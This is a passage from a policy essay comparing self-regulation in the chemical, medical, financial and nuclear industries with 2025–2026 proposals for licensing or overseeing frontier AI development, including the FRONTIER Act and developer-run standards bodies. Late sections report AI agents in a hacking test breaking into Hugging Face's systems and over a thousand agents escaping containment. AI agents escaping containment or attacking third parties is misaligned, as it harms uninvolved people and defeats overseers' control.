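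The published version of their study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, uses another method to allow for the possibility that companies that chose to join may have differed from the others from the start. It relies on factors that made a company more likely to join but should not have affected pollution at the factory in question, such as the characteristics of the company's other factories. It finds that membership raised a factory's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar factories outside the scheme. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year across the industry, so the increase offset roughly four years of normal progress.

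The same two researchers found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimate that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 factories, a fall of 69%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate dropped to 0.66 accidents per 100 factories. Both methods suggest that membership reduced accidents, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain.

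One plausible explanation is that accidents harm a company more than routine pollution does. An explosion can wreck the company's own factory and attract news coverage, while a small daily release of solvent does neither. If this is right, companies followed the scheme's advice where it also served their own interests.

Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to other chemical companies after a major industry crisis, and less once Responsible Care began. The scheme seems to have protected the industry's reputation whether or not its members polluted less. Any industry scheme that the public cannot easily check carries this danger, because a better reputation may also reduce pressure for a law.

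The association made outside certification mandatory in 2005, but this seems to have made little difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 factories and found no detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents. Auditors may find little to object to when the code they check against is vague.

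According to the industry's own more recent figures, in the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024), members have cut their sulphur oxide emissions by 45% since 2017, while their emissions of hazardous air pollutants have risen by 2%. The number of factories reporting hazardous pollutants rose by 14%, so the average factory released less of them. The figures do not compare members with companies outside the scheme.

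### The General Medical Council

The Medical Act of 1858 replaced the College's local monopoly with a national register of doctors. Parliament created the General Medical Council (GMC) to keep the register and strike off doctors guilty of serious crimes or professional misconduct. Registered doctors could practise anywhere in the country, whichever recognised university or medical body had examined them.

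Under the Medical Act 1858, people could still treat patients without being on the register, but they could be fined up to £20 for falsely claiming to be registered and could not sue patients for their fees. This was close to what Milton Friedman later called certification, because patients could find out who had qualified and were still free to choose someone who had not.

Doctors still ran the system. The medical colleges, the universities and the Crown chose the first General Medical Council (GMC), and doctors later elected many of its members. After a 2003 reform, elected doctors held 19 of the 35 seats. Registered doctors fund the GMC through annual fees.

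Two scandals badly damaged public trust in this arrangement. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary in the 1980s and 1990s, surgeons kept operating on babies' hearts even though an unusually high number of their patients were dying. In 2000, a jury convicted Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester, of murdering 15 patients, and a public inquiry later put the likely total at about 250. A court had convicted Shipman in 1976 of forging prescriptions for a drug he was addicted to, but the GMC had given him a warning and let him keep practising.

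Harold Shipman's drug conviction gave little hint that he would murder patients, so a stricter General Medical Council (GMC) might not have stopped him. But Dame Janet Smith, the judge who led the inquiry into his crimes, concluded that most of the GMC's members still had an old culture of protecting doctors. The King's Fund, a health charity, wrote that such cases raised doubts about whether self-regulation was fit for purpose.

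In 2008 ministers ended elections to the General Medical Council. A memorandum by the UK government (2008) explains that a fully appointed council would replace the existing mix of appointed lay members and elected and appointed doctors. From 2009 the council had 24 members, half of them doctors and half lay people, according to the General Medical Council. The government later proposed reducing it to eight members, but settled on twelve after most people who replied to its consultation objected, according to a UK government news story.

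Ministers also changed how the GMC judges doctors. A UK government consultation set out plans to give the tribunal service that hears cases against doctors its own legal status as a committee of the GMC. This partly separated the people who investigate a doctor from the people who decide the case, a separation the College's censors never had. Another public body, the Professional Standards Authority, reviews the GMC's work and can challenge a tribunal's decision in court if it seems too lenient to protect the public.

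Nobody has measured whether patients became safer when elected doctors lost their majority on the General Medical Council. The Council's *2009 Annual Statistics* count complaints and their outcomes at each stage, but a rise in complaints could mean either that doctors were getting worse or that patients had become more willing to complain. The change also applied to every doctor in the country at once, so researchers have no comparison group, as with INPO's universal membership.

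### Shared costs, expulsion and the government

| | FINRA | INPO | Responsible Care | GMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to other members of one member's failure | Usually small | Very large | Large for reputation | Small at first, then loss of self-rule |
| Power to expel | Yes, after SEC review | No legal power to close a plant, but insurers and the NRC add pressure | Only from the association, and unused in its first decade | Yes, by removal from the register |
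| Government's power to step in | SEC can change rules and review penalties | NRC can shut a plant | No formal role in the scheme | Parliament and ministers can rewrite its constitution |
| Measured results | Many repeat offenders | Good reputation, but no comparison group | Worse on pollution, better on accidents | No clear measure |

Self-regulation seems to depend heavily on whether one member's failure harms the others. A nuclear operator could lose its business because of another operator's mistake, so it had reason to want strict inspections of everyone, including itself. A broker, by contrast, may gain a customer when a rival cheats one. The College's physicians were more like the brokers, since a patient who left one of them in anger might well go to another. They had much more reason to fear competition than a colleague's bad treatment of patients.

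After Bhopal, every chemical company had an interest in improving the industry's reputation, but that did not make self-regulation work, because each could benefit while leaving the expense of cleaner factories to the others. King and Lenox suggest that such schemes need penalties from "informed outsiders", people who know enough to judge a company's performance and are independent of its competitors. Certification after 2005 had disappointing results, which suggests that outside inspection alone is not enough. In the nuclear industry, by contrast, companies that ignored INPO knew that the NRC could close their reactors.

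The power to expel also has limits. FINRA can bar brokers from the industry, yet many with bad records still work in it. Because expulsion is so severe, a regulator may save it for the worst cases, and courts will want to examine it closely. INPO's ranking of companies is milder, but it applies to every company every year.

Besides backing up the penalties that members impose on each other, a government can reform a regulator that works badly. British ministers could take control of the General Medical Council (GMC) away from elected doctors without abolishing the register, whereas the College's excluded licentiates spent decades petitioning and suing for a vote. Governments may still be slow to act. Doctors had dominated the GMC for about 150 years before ministers ended their majority.

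These lessons rest on four cases that may not be typical. Nash, who studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, notes that such codes have appeared only in industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe. King and Lenox could evaluate Responsible Care because chemical factories must report their emissions, and they warn that a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. INPO became the subject of a book and won many admirers partly because it appeared to work. Industries that tried to form a safety body and gave up have left much less evidence to study.

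Creating a self-regulating body before a disaster may also be unusual. INPO and Responsible Care both began after disasters frightened the companies involved, and the GMC lost its elected majority after Shipman. Officials considered copying INPO for offshore oil drilling in 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, and the co-chairman of the presidential commission wanted any new body to work alongside strong federal regulation. It may be much harder to persuade competing companies to inspect one another if their industry has not yet had a disaster.

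## What has been proposed and tried for frontier AI

Frontier AI has not had a disaster on the scale of Bhopal or Three Mile Island, but the heads of two leading developers called for a regulator in 2026, and members of Congress from both parties have drafted bills on frontier models. Different plans would leave decisions to a government agency, a body that the developers fund, competing private inspectors or the engineers' own profession. The plans also differ over what should need permission. Several would control the release of finished models, and one would license the people who build them. None of the main plans of 2025 and 2026 clearly proposes a licence to train models.

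### Early calls for a licence

In May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to take licences away from companies that broke its safety standards. That July Markus Anderljung and colleagues considered licences for frontier models among several options in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They called industry self-regulation an important first step but thought governments would also have to act.

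Some later drafts were stricter. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published a model bill, never enacted, that included criminal as well as civil liability and gave the government emergency powers. The blogger Zvi reviewed it at the time in *RTFB*. A bill before the U.S. Congress in the same period, which also never became law, would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, chips and rented computing power.

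### Licensing the engineers

Sharma's plan to license engineers, published in a law review in 2025, would cover anyone who builds commercial AI products. Engineers would have to complete standard training, show that they were competent and follow technical and ethical rules. Professional tribunals would hear complaints from colleagues or the public. An engineer who fell below the minimum standard could lose the right to work.

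Her main example comes from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when developers built hundreds of AI tools for diagnosing patients and predicting the spread of the disease, some within four weeks. Researchers who later studied the tools found basic errors in how they had been trained and tested, and judged none ready for real patients, though hospitals were already using some. Under her scheme such errors would be malpractice, and engineers who could lose their licence would have a reason to refuse if an employer told them to rush out a product.

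An examiner can test for basic errors, as the American states could test whether a midwife kept her hands clean. It is harder to say what an examination for engineers of frontier models should contain, because nobody yet knows how to make such models reliably safe. Bryan Choi, another legal scholar, doubts that a professional standard of care suits AI engineers while their field is young and has no agreed standards. Sharma, by contrast, thinks that organising engineers as a profession would push them to develop those standards. That could happen, but the College organised London's physicians for more than a century without finding out which of their treatments worked.

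Under Sharma's licence, a company would need licensed engineers to carry out a training run for a commercial product, but it would not need approval for the run itself. The rule would cover far more people than the staff of a few frontier developers, because it would apply equally to someone building a diagnostic tool for one hospital.

### Competing private certifiers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed a voluntary system. The government would approve and oversee competing private certifiers, and a developer could sign up with one or with none. If the certifier found that the developer met a high standard of care, the law would protect the developer from claims for damages when customers misused its models. For example, a person who lost money to a fraudster who used a certified developer's model could sue the fraudster but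 generally not the developer.

Ball would have the certifiers examine whole companies rather than individual models, because developers adjust their models almost every week. Ball points out that legal definitions based on computing power missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from further training after the main run. A fixed threshold also covers more and more small firms as computing gets cheaper. A certifier that examined the company could look at its research practices, its security and the models it used only internally. This would let the certifier see how the company trains its models, though the developer would still not need permission to begin training.

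The plan depends on developers wanting the legal protection. If injured people rarely win cases against AI companies, the protection gives developers little, and a careless developer may prefer to stay outside the system. Sharma writes that people suing technology companies have had little success so far, which suggests the incentive may be weak unless courts become more willing to award damages.

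Competition between certifiers has the same advantages and dangers as competition between the authorities that licensed provincial doctors in the eighteenth century. A developer could escape an unreasonable certifier, or look for an easy one. Ball includes safeguards against certifiers lowering their standards to win business. Their success would depend largely on whether the government was willing to withdraw its approval from a certifier that many developers liked.

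### Bodies modelled on FINRA

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body for AI. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, he wants it to resemble FINRA and answer to the US government. Its board would be mostly independent and would include Turing Award winners and people from industry, government and the open-source community.

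At first, developers would voluntarily hand over their models up to 30 days before release. The body would test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons and whether it deceived people. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the United States, even if it came from abroad or was free to download. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* adds that the body would update its benchmarks every quarter and that start-ups and academics would be exempt. The exemption makes sense while few of them can afford to train a frontier model, but it would be a serious gap if one of them trained one.

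Hassabis also suggested that the body could coordinate "a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". This is the part of his plan that would affect training. A slowdown could give researchers time to fix a dangerous problem without any one company losing its place to the others. But an agreement between competitors to slow development could break US antitrust law, so Congress would probably have to allow it. It is unclear what would happen to a developer that refused.

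Thomas, a lawyer, proposed a self-regulatory organisation for AI in April 2026. Google published a plan of this kind in June. In July Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop another, for a regulator that would report to the SEC, and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. Thomas found that no plan of this kind explained who would check that developers obeyed the rules or what would happen to those that did not.

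Thomas's own design is the most detailed. Any company with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations would have to join. Only a handful of models on the market in July 2026 had used that much computing. The supervising agency would control the threshold so that existing members could not set it to suit themselves. The agency would eventually replace the threshold with a test of what models can do. Unlike Hassabis, Thomas wants start-ups that develop frontier models to be members, so that they have a say in the rules. Foreign developers would have to obey the rules but could not vote.

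The board would work as follows:

- **Majority.** Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three.
- **Industry seats.** Member companies would elect these governors together, and no company would have a seat by right once membership had grown large enough.
- **Independent seats.** A candidate would need the support of most industry governors and most of the sitting independent governors. The supervising agency could veto the choice.
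- **Removal.** Only the board could remove a governor, and terms would last more than four years.

The organisation's technical staff would draft rules for the board and the supervising agency to approve. The agency could also request a rule on a particular danger by a set deadline, and write the rule itself if the organisation's answer was inadequate. Separate enforcement staff would audit how developers chose their data, trained their models and monitored them after release. A model would have to pass safety tests before anyone, including the developer's own employees, could use it.

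Each developer would also appoint safety officers. Together they would form a committee that could report directly to the board, so an officer worried about a new danger would not have to rely on an employer to report it. Officers who signed off safety tests might need a licence from the organisation, which they could keep if they changed jobs. This borrows part of Sharma's idea but applies it to far fewer people.

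The organisation could order extra tests for a borderline model or closer monitoring of a repeat offender, but Thomas would leave large fines and the suspension of released models mainly to the supervising agency. His developer-supported body would therefore have weaker powers in practice than FINRA.

Thomas's strongest argument for a private body is that it could pay enough to hire good AI engineers. He estimates that they cost about $1 million a year each, more than Congress lets civil servants earn. A levy on companies that supply computing power would fund their salaries, so no single developer could threaten to withhold its money. He admits that Congress could give a government agency the same hiring freedom and source of income, but says it never has.

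He also argues that a private board would be more independent of politics, now that the president can remove the heads of supposedly independent agencies at will. This is only partly convincing, because an agency under the president's control would still approve the organisation's rules and budget and could veto its independent governors.

### Government regulators and the bills in Congress

Axios reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has called for a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models. An aircraft maker can design a plane before the aviation agency approves it for passengers, so the comparison fits permission to release a model better than permission to train one.

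Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, took a similar approach in September 2025. Their bill would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers that did not comply would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days. MIRI Technical Governance Team's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* notes that the plan could include licensing and that the bill lets the department consider nationalisation.

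The FRONTIER Act sets out more detailed powers. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, with five cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Revisions followed in November, so some of the July terms described here may have changed.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious safety incidents. Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, and had more than $50 million in revenue, would also have to publish a safety plan, follow it and pay for a yearly outside audit. The bill defines a "catastrophic risk" as a material risk that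 a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

The bill would require the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to hire an independent verification organisation. A new official in the Department of Commerce would license these organisations, but not the developers. To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry. It could lose the licence if a model it had approved turned out to be too dangerous, unless the developer had ignored its warning about the problem.

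An inspector that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model's release, its use inside the company or its development, which would include training. An emergency order would work in stages:

1. The Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but not if the danger was too urgent.
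2. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from that request to decide. The Secretary would have to show that the evidence justified the order.
3. A final order would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it, but only after making a new finding of danger.
4. The developer could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington. Until then no court could review the provisional order, except on constitutional grounds.

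A developer could therefore lose 45 days of training before any judge considered whether the danger was real. That is a serious setback in such a fast-moving industry, but requiring a full trial first would make the power useless in an emergency.

The penalties are large, at least for smaller companies. Breaking an emergency order would bring a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day, and a person who did so wilfully could face up to 10 years in prison. A company with $5 billion in revenue over three years takes in about $4.6 million a day, so it could not ignore such a fine for long. The bill's ordinary fine, up to $1 million per violation per day, is about a fifth of that company's daily revenue, but only about 2% for a company ten times as large.

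The government could raise the bill's threshold by regulation but would need a new law to lower it. Ball expects a given AI ability to become about ten times cheaper within a year, partly because training methods improve. If he is right, developers could soon train models as dangerous as today's largest ones while staying below the threshold.

The July text would also stop states from making their own rules on safety reports, audits and incident reporting for frontier models. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says this provision targets laws in California, New York and Illinois. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the bill as mainly about visibility, but with a "big stick attached".

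Another group of representatives, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, published an outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act, on November 19. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes compulsory safety plans, incident reports, outside checks, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. States could adopt stronger rules. Jacobs said, "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception". The sponsors were still seeking expert advice on the bill's text.

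Many campaigners agree with her. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a broad group of other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders asking Congress to let the government, rather than the companies, set binding safety standards.

Whoever sets the standards will need tests that can tell a dangerous model from a safe one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the most important requirements in OpenAI's plan for a federal law, published in June, rely on methods that do not yet exist. The FRONTIER Act leaves part of this problem to the inspectors, who would have to propose their own methods when applying for a licence.

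### Which plans would control training

| Plan | Who decides | What needs permission | Power over training | Heaviest penalty described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed engineers | The engineers' profession | Work on commercial AI products | Indirect | Loss of the right to work |
| Private certifiers | Competing bodies approved by government | Nothing, since joining is voluntary | Checks on a developer's practices | Loss of legal protection |
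| Hassabis's standards body | A mostly independent board, funded by industry | Release in the US, once tests are compulsory | Could coordinate a slowdown | Exclusion from the US market |
| Detailed self-regulatory design | A mostly independent board, under a government agency | Release and internal use | Rules and audits | Large fines or suspension, mainly by the agency |
| Amodei's agency | Government | Probably release | Unclear | Blocking a model |
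| FRONTIER Act, July text | Government, with licensed inspectors | Nothing in advance | Emergency suspension | Prison for wilfully breaking an emergency order |
| SAFE AI outline | Government | Unclear | Emergency power, details unclear | Civil penalties |

The FRONTIER Act contains the clearest power to stop training, but a developer could begin a training run without permission. The slowdown Hassabis proposed could affect every leading developer at once, though he seems to rely on their cooperation. The licence Altman proposed in 2023 came closer to a training licence than either, because it would have covered AI work above a certain level and not only finished products.

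None of these plans lets a body run by developers do more than fine or exclude. Among the current plans, only the FRONTIER Act mentions prison, and under that act a government official would issue the order, prosecutors would bring the case and a court would try it.

### The federal restrictions of 2026

The US government began to control some releases before Congress passed any of these bills. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit frontier models for review. Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the review as voluntary and 30 days long. The order said it did not authorise compulsory licensing.

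Ten days later the Department of Commerce applied export controls to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, and the public lost access to both. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating to restore access, with no published procedure to follow. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The company said the government had asked it to limit the launch, and Altman said publicly that he had planned a general release. The administration had approved a general release by July 8.

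*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that the government was in effect licensing models when it decided what standard a model had to meet, who could use it first and when the public could have it. The left-leaning institute sees the restrictions on Anthropic as a threat to every other developer, which would explain why OpenAI agreed to a "voluntary" request two weeks later.

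The timing supports that reading but does not prove it. OpenAI may have shared the government's worries about the model, or wanted good relations with an important customer. The institute accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been justified. Its stronger complaint is about secrecy. The Defense Department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, and without public rules an outsider cannot tell whether a decision was made for safety or as punishment. An administration could also give its political allies early access, or delay a model to help a competitor in which the president's family had invested. The institute offers no evidence that either has happened.

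The administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for frontier models in early August but had not published it by October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) appeared. According to that article, nobody outside the process could say which models the framework covered, who had seen it or whether developers could still share models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the institute's earlier article, so the two are not independent criticisms.

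The developers also had reason to dislike the arrangement, because a company can plan more easily around a published rule, even a strict one, than around a phone call from an official. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call", and Thomas wrote that neither the companies nor, apparently, the government thought the improvised approach was working.

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on safety plans, transparency and incident reports for frontier models, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. California's law requires developers to report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. Developers do not need the state's permission to train or release a model.

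### A lawsuit and a delayed training run

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Representative Suhas Subramanyam responded by asking for the FRONTIER Act to include rules on containing models and for a committee to take up the bill in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

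California sued OpenAI over the break-in on November 16. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The case is too new to show how well courts can handle such incidents, and a lawsuit can begin only after something has gone wrong. But the judge hearing it neither competes with OpenAI nor depends on its money.

A licence that covered only release might not have prevented the break-in, because the agents were in a test, not in a product OpenAI was selling. Thomas's design and the FRONTIER Act both cover models developers use internally, so they fit this kind of accident better. Even they might have failed to prevent it if the rules had treated testing as a safety measure rather than a source of danger.

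On November 30, two weeks after California sued, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and its methods for making the model behave as intended. He said no incident had prompted the decision, and smaller experiments continued. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

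The delay affected training directly, which none of the federal restrictions had done. But Anthropic chose how long it would last and could end it at any time, and competitors were free to carry on. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

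## Where a licensing body run by AI developers would resemble the College

If frontier developers issued training licences, they would be judging their own competitors. The College's censors had the same conflict of interest, but the developers' could be worse. The College had about forty physicians in the early seventeenth century, so one newcomer took few patients from each. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, expects a self-regulatory organisation for AI to have perhaps a dozen members, and a single strong rival could take business from all of them.

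### Who would judge applicants

The proposal in that April article would have given developers more power than the detailed design Thomas published in July. He wanted the government to recognise the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that every major developer except xAI had joined, as the regulator. Each company would have had its own seat on the board, alongside some independent directors, and staff on loan from the companies would have helped write the audit rules. A newcomer would have been regulated by a board that included all its established rivals. The July design replaces the company seats with elected industry seats and gives independent governors a majority, which removes the closest resemblance to the College.

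Incumbents would still help choose the independent governors, because each candidate would need the support of most industry governors. Suppose the board has seven independent governors and five from industry. Three industry governors could block any candidate. If all five later wanted to keep a competitor out, they would need only two independents to form a majority.

Independent governors may also lose their independence in office. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, describes a worry about FINRA called "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest and the board gradually gives less attention to the public. They compare a regulator funded by AI companies to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies whose debts they rated.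 The College, similarly, got part of its income from the fees and fines of the people it judged. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would fund safety standards entirely from outside the industry and let developers fund only shared testing equipment.

### What the entry test would measure

An examiner has to decide on a training licence before the model exists, so they can assess only the applicant's staff, plans and precautions. It is easiest to check whether the applicant works the way established developers do. The College's censors made a similar check when they questioned young doctors about Galen.

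Thomas's suggested rules vary in how well they avoid this problem. A minimum testing period before release requires the same of every company. A minimum share of revenue spent on safety is easy to audit but shows little about whether the spending made anything safer. The rule also hardly makes sense for a start-up with no revenue.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024) explain in *An FDA for AI?* that drugs are easier to regulate than frontier models. Regulators know where to look for most of a drug's dangers, such as liver damage, and trials are often large enough to estimate how common they are. Nobody can yet list the ways a frontier model might cause harm, let alone estimate how likely each is. The Council on Foreign Relations piece adds that models soon master the standard tests, that published results often omit their uncertainty, and that a certificate may be out of date the next day if the developer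 changes the system.

Still, AI examiners have some better tests than the College's questions about Galen. They can check directly whether a finished model gives useful help with a biological weapon. They could also make a developer pause at intervals during training and test the unfinished model. These interim tests would be imperfect, because, as *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025) points out, a model's abilities and tendencies are hardest to determine during training.

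A fair entry test would therefore probably be short. An examiner can check in advance whether a thief could easily copy the model, whether staff can stop a training run quickly, and whether the computers used for dangerous tests are cut off from the internet. These precautions are the closest AI equivalent of the clean hands that American states required of midwives. The further a test goes beyond them, the more likely examiners are to favor applicants who resemble themselves.

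### Whether anyone could see unlicensed training

A healer could treat a patient in a private bedroom, and the College often learned of it only when somebody complained. Training a frontier model is much harder to hide. If an AI chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in several plans, would need about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. With cooling, they might use 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes.

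The number of companies to watch is also small. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten frontier developers in the United States, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approving products in advance works best in an industry with few firms, because a regulator can keep track of them all. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026 could make this easier. It would require the Department of Energy to report on every AI data centre each quarter and give it powers to inspect and subpoena, according to Congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Inspectors would still have to work out what a data centre's chips were being used for.

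This advantage may not last. If the computing needed for a given ability fell tenfold each year, then two years from now a developer could match today's 29,000-chip run with 290 chips, which would fit in one room. A developer can also train a small model on a stronger model's answers. This technique, called distillation, reproduces some of the stronger model's ability without repeating its training.

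Even an honest developer might not know whether it needed a licence. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the count of operations should include failed training runs, the computing used to generate artificial training data, or learning that continues after release. They also imagine a model above the threshold that invents a more efficient design, which the developer uses to train a second model below the threshold. A law could answer each of these questions, but companies would have reason to arrange their work to stay just under the threshold. The College could charge its £5 a month without measuring how much medicine a man had practised.

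Foreign developers would be even harder to regulate, because American law has little power over a data centre abroad, just as the College's special powers applied only within seven miles of London. Thomas would instead bar American cloud companies from offering a foreign model until it had passed the same safety tests. He expects this to restrict businesses more effectively than determined individuals, who could still reach the model. The rule would limit the model's use in the United States but would not prevent its training.

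### Who would bear the harm

Most of the irregular practitioners the College pursued endangered patients who had chosen them, but a frontier model can harm people who have never heard of its developer. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment before the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that had not agreed to take part in the test.

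This difference strengthens the argument for a licence and changes the mistakes a developer-run body would probably make. It could demand too much of newcomers, as Leland's theory predicts, and require too few precautions of its own members, because strangers would bear much of the harm. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that each of the three leading developers had weakened or worked around its own safety commitments over the previous two years.

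Thomas accepts much of this record but blames competition for it. He notes that Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models because it saw little point in binding itself while rivals moved ahead, and that OpenAI cut the time it spent on testing. If he is right, a rule that bound every developer would remove much of the competitive pressure.

Developers also share an interest that the College's physicians mostly lacked. If a developer expects another company's mistake to bring restrictions like those of June 2026 on all developers, it has a reason to want strict inspections, as nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island. This reason is weaker if the developer expects the government to punish only the company that made the mistake.

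### Government favour

Courtiers' letters repeatedly persuaded the College to license people it had called incompetent. For an AI developer, the most useful patron would be the president. Thomas proposes a private board whose governors the president cannot remove. Such a board could refuse a White House request to license a favoured company more easily than an agency head could, although the president could still press it through the supervising agency.

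Favouritism could also keep a company out, whereas most of the letters in the College's minutes were requests to admit or release someone. ARI wants Congress to write a clear procedure for restricting a model, so that penalties do not depend on "political whims".

Incumbents already have better access to government than a new company would. Altman and Hassabis attended a working lunch with President Trump and other leaders at the G7 summit in June 2026. This is not evidence of favouritism, but a start-up refused a licence would struggle to get a similar chance to complain to those leaders.

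### Who could go to prison

No current plan would let a developer-run body jail anyone. Some AI bills do include prison terms, which are far longer than those in the College's charter of 1617.

| Proposal or law | Offence | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Charter of the College, 1617 | Practising without a licence | 7 days, or longer if the fine was unpaid |
| Hawley's bill on China, 2025 | Helping AI development in China | 20 years |
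| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Wilfully breaking an emergency order | 10 years |
| Sanders and Casar's bill, 2026 | Breaking a ban on superintelligence or a pause in AI development | 20 years |

The last of these comes closest to punishing unlicensed training. Sanders and Casar write in their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, that the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. If the agency reviewed training runs in advance, its approval would work like a training licence. The bill would also permanently ban any system that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A jury would need a more exact definition, because developers and prosecutors could easily disagree about whether an existing model already fell under the ban.

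It is unclear whom the bill would send to prison. The summary applies the prison sentence to "persons", while companies would face a "corporate death penalty". Gizmodo takes "persons" to mean the individuals in charge, but the headline of TechSpot's *New Bernie Sanders bill would ban superintelligent AI* applies the threat to developers, a term that could include ordinary engineers. Sanders's office compared the prison sentence to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

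The FRONTIER Act's requirement that a person act wilfully makes executives the more likely defendants. An executive who received an order to stop and told staff to continue would be much easier to convict than an engineer who had never seen the order. An engineer who knew about the order and restarted the run could also be guilty. The College rarely had to make this distinction, because the healer it jailed had usually both chosen the treatment and given it.

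Hawley's bill raised the opposite worry, that people who develop nothing could be imprisoned. IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face $1M Fine or 20 Years in Prison* suggested that someone might violate it just by downloading the Chinese AI tool DeepSeek, but considered such an extreme bill unlikely to pass. Gizmodo considered Sanders and Casar's bill very unlikely to pass under the current administration. For now, then, probably nobody would go to prison for training a frontier model without permission.

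Sanders and Casar want the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but a treaty would not change who runs the trials, because treaties normally leave punishment to each country. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires its members to make the activities it bans crimes under their own laws.

### What American law would allow

A private body could not imprison people as the College's censors did, because imprisonment as a punishment in the United States requires a criminal law, a prosecution and a trial. The Supreme Court held in *Wong Wing v. United States* (1896) that even Congress could not have a Chinese immigrant sent to hard labour without a judicial trial. If Congress made unlicensed training a crime, a developer-run body could only report suspects to prosecutors and give evidence.

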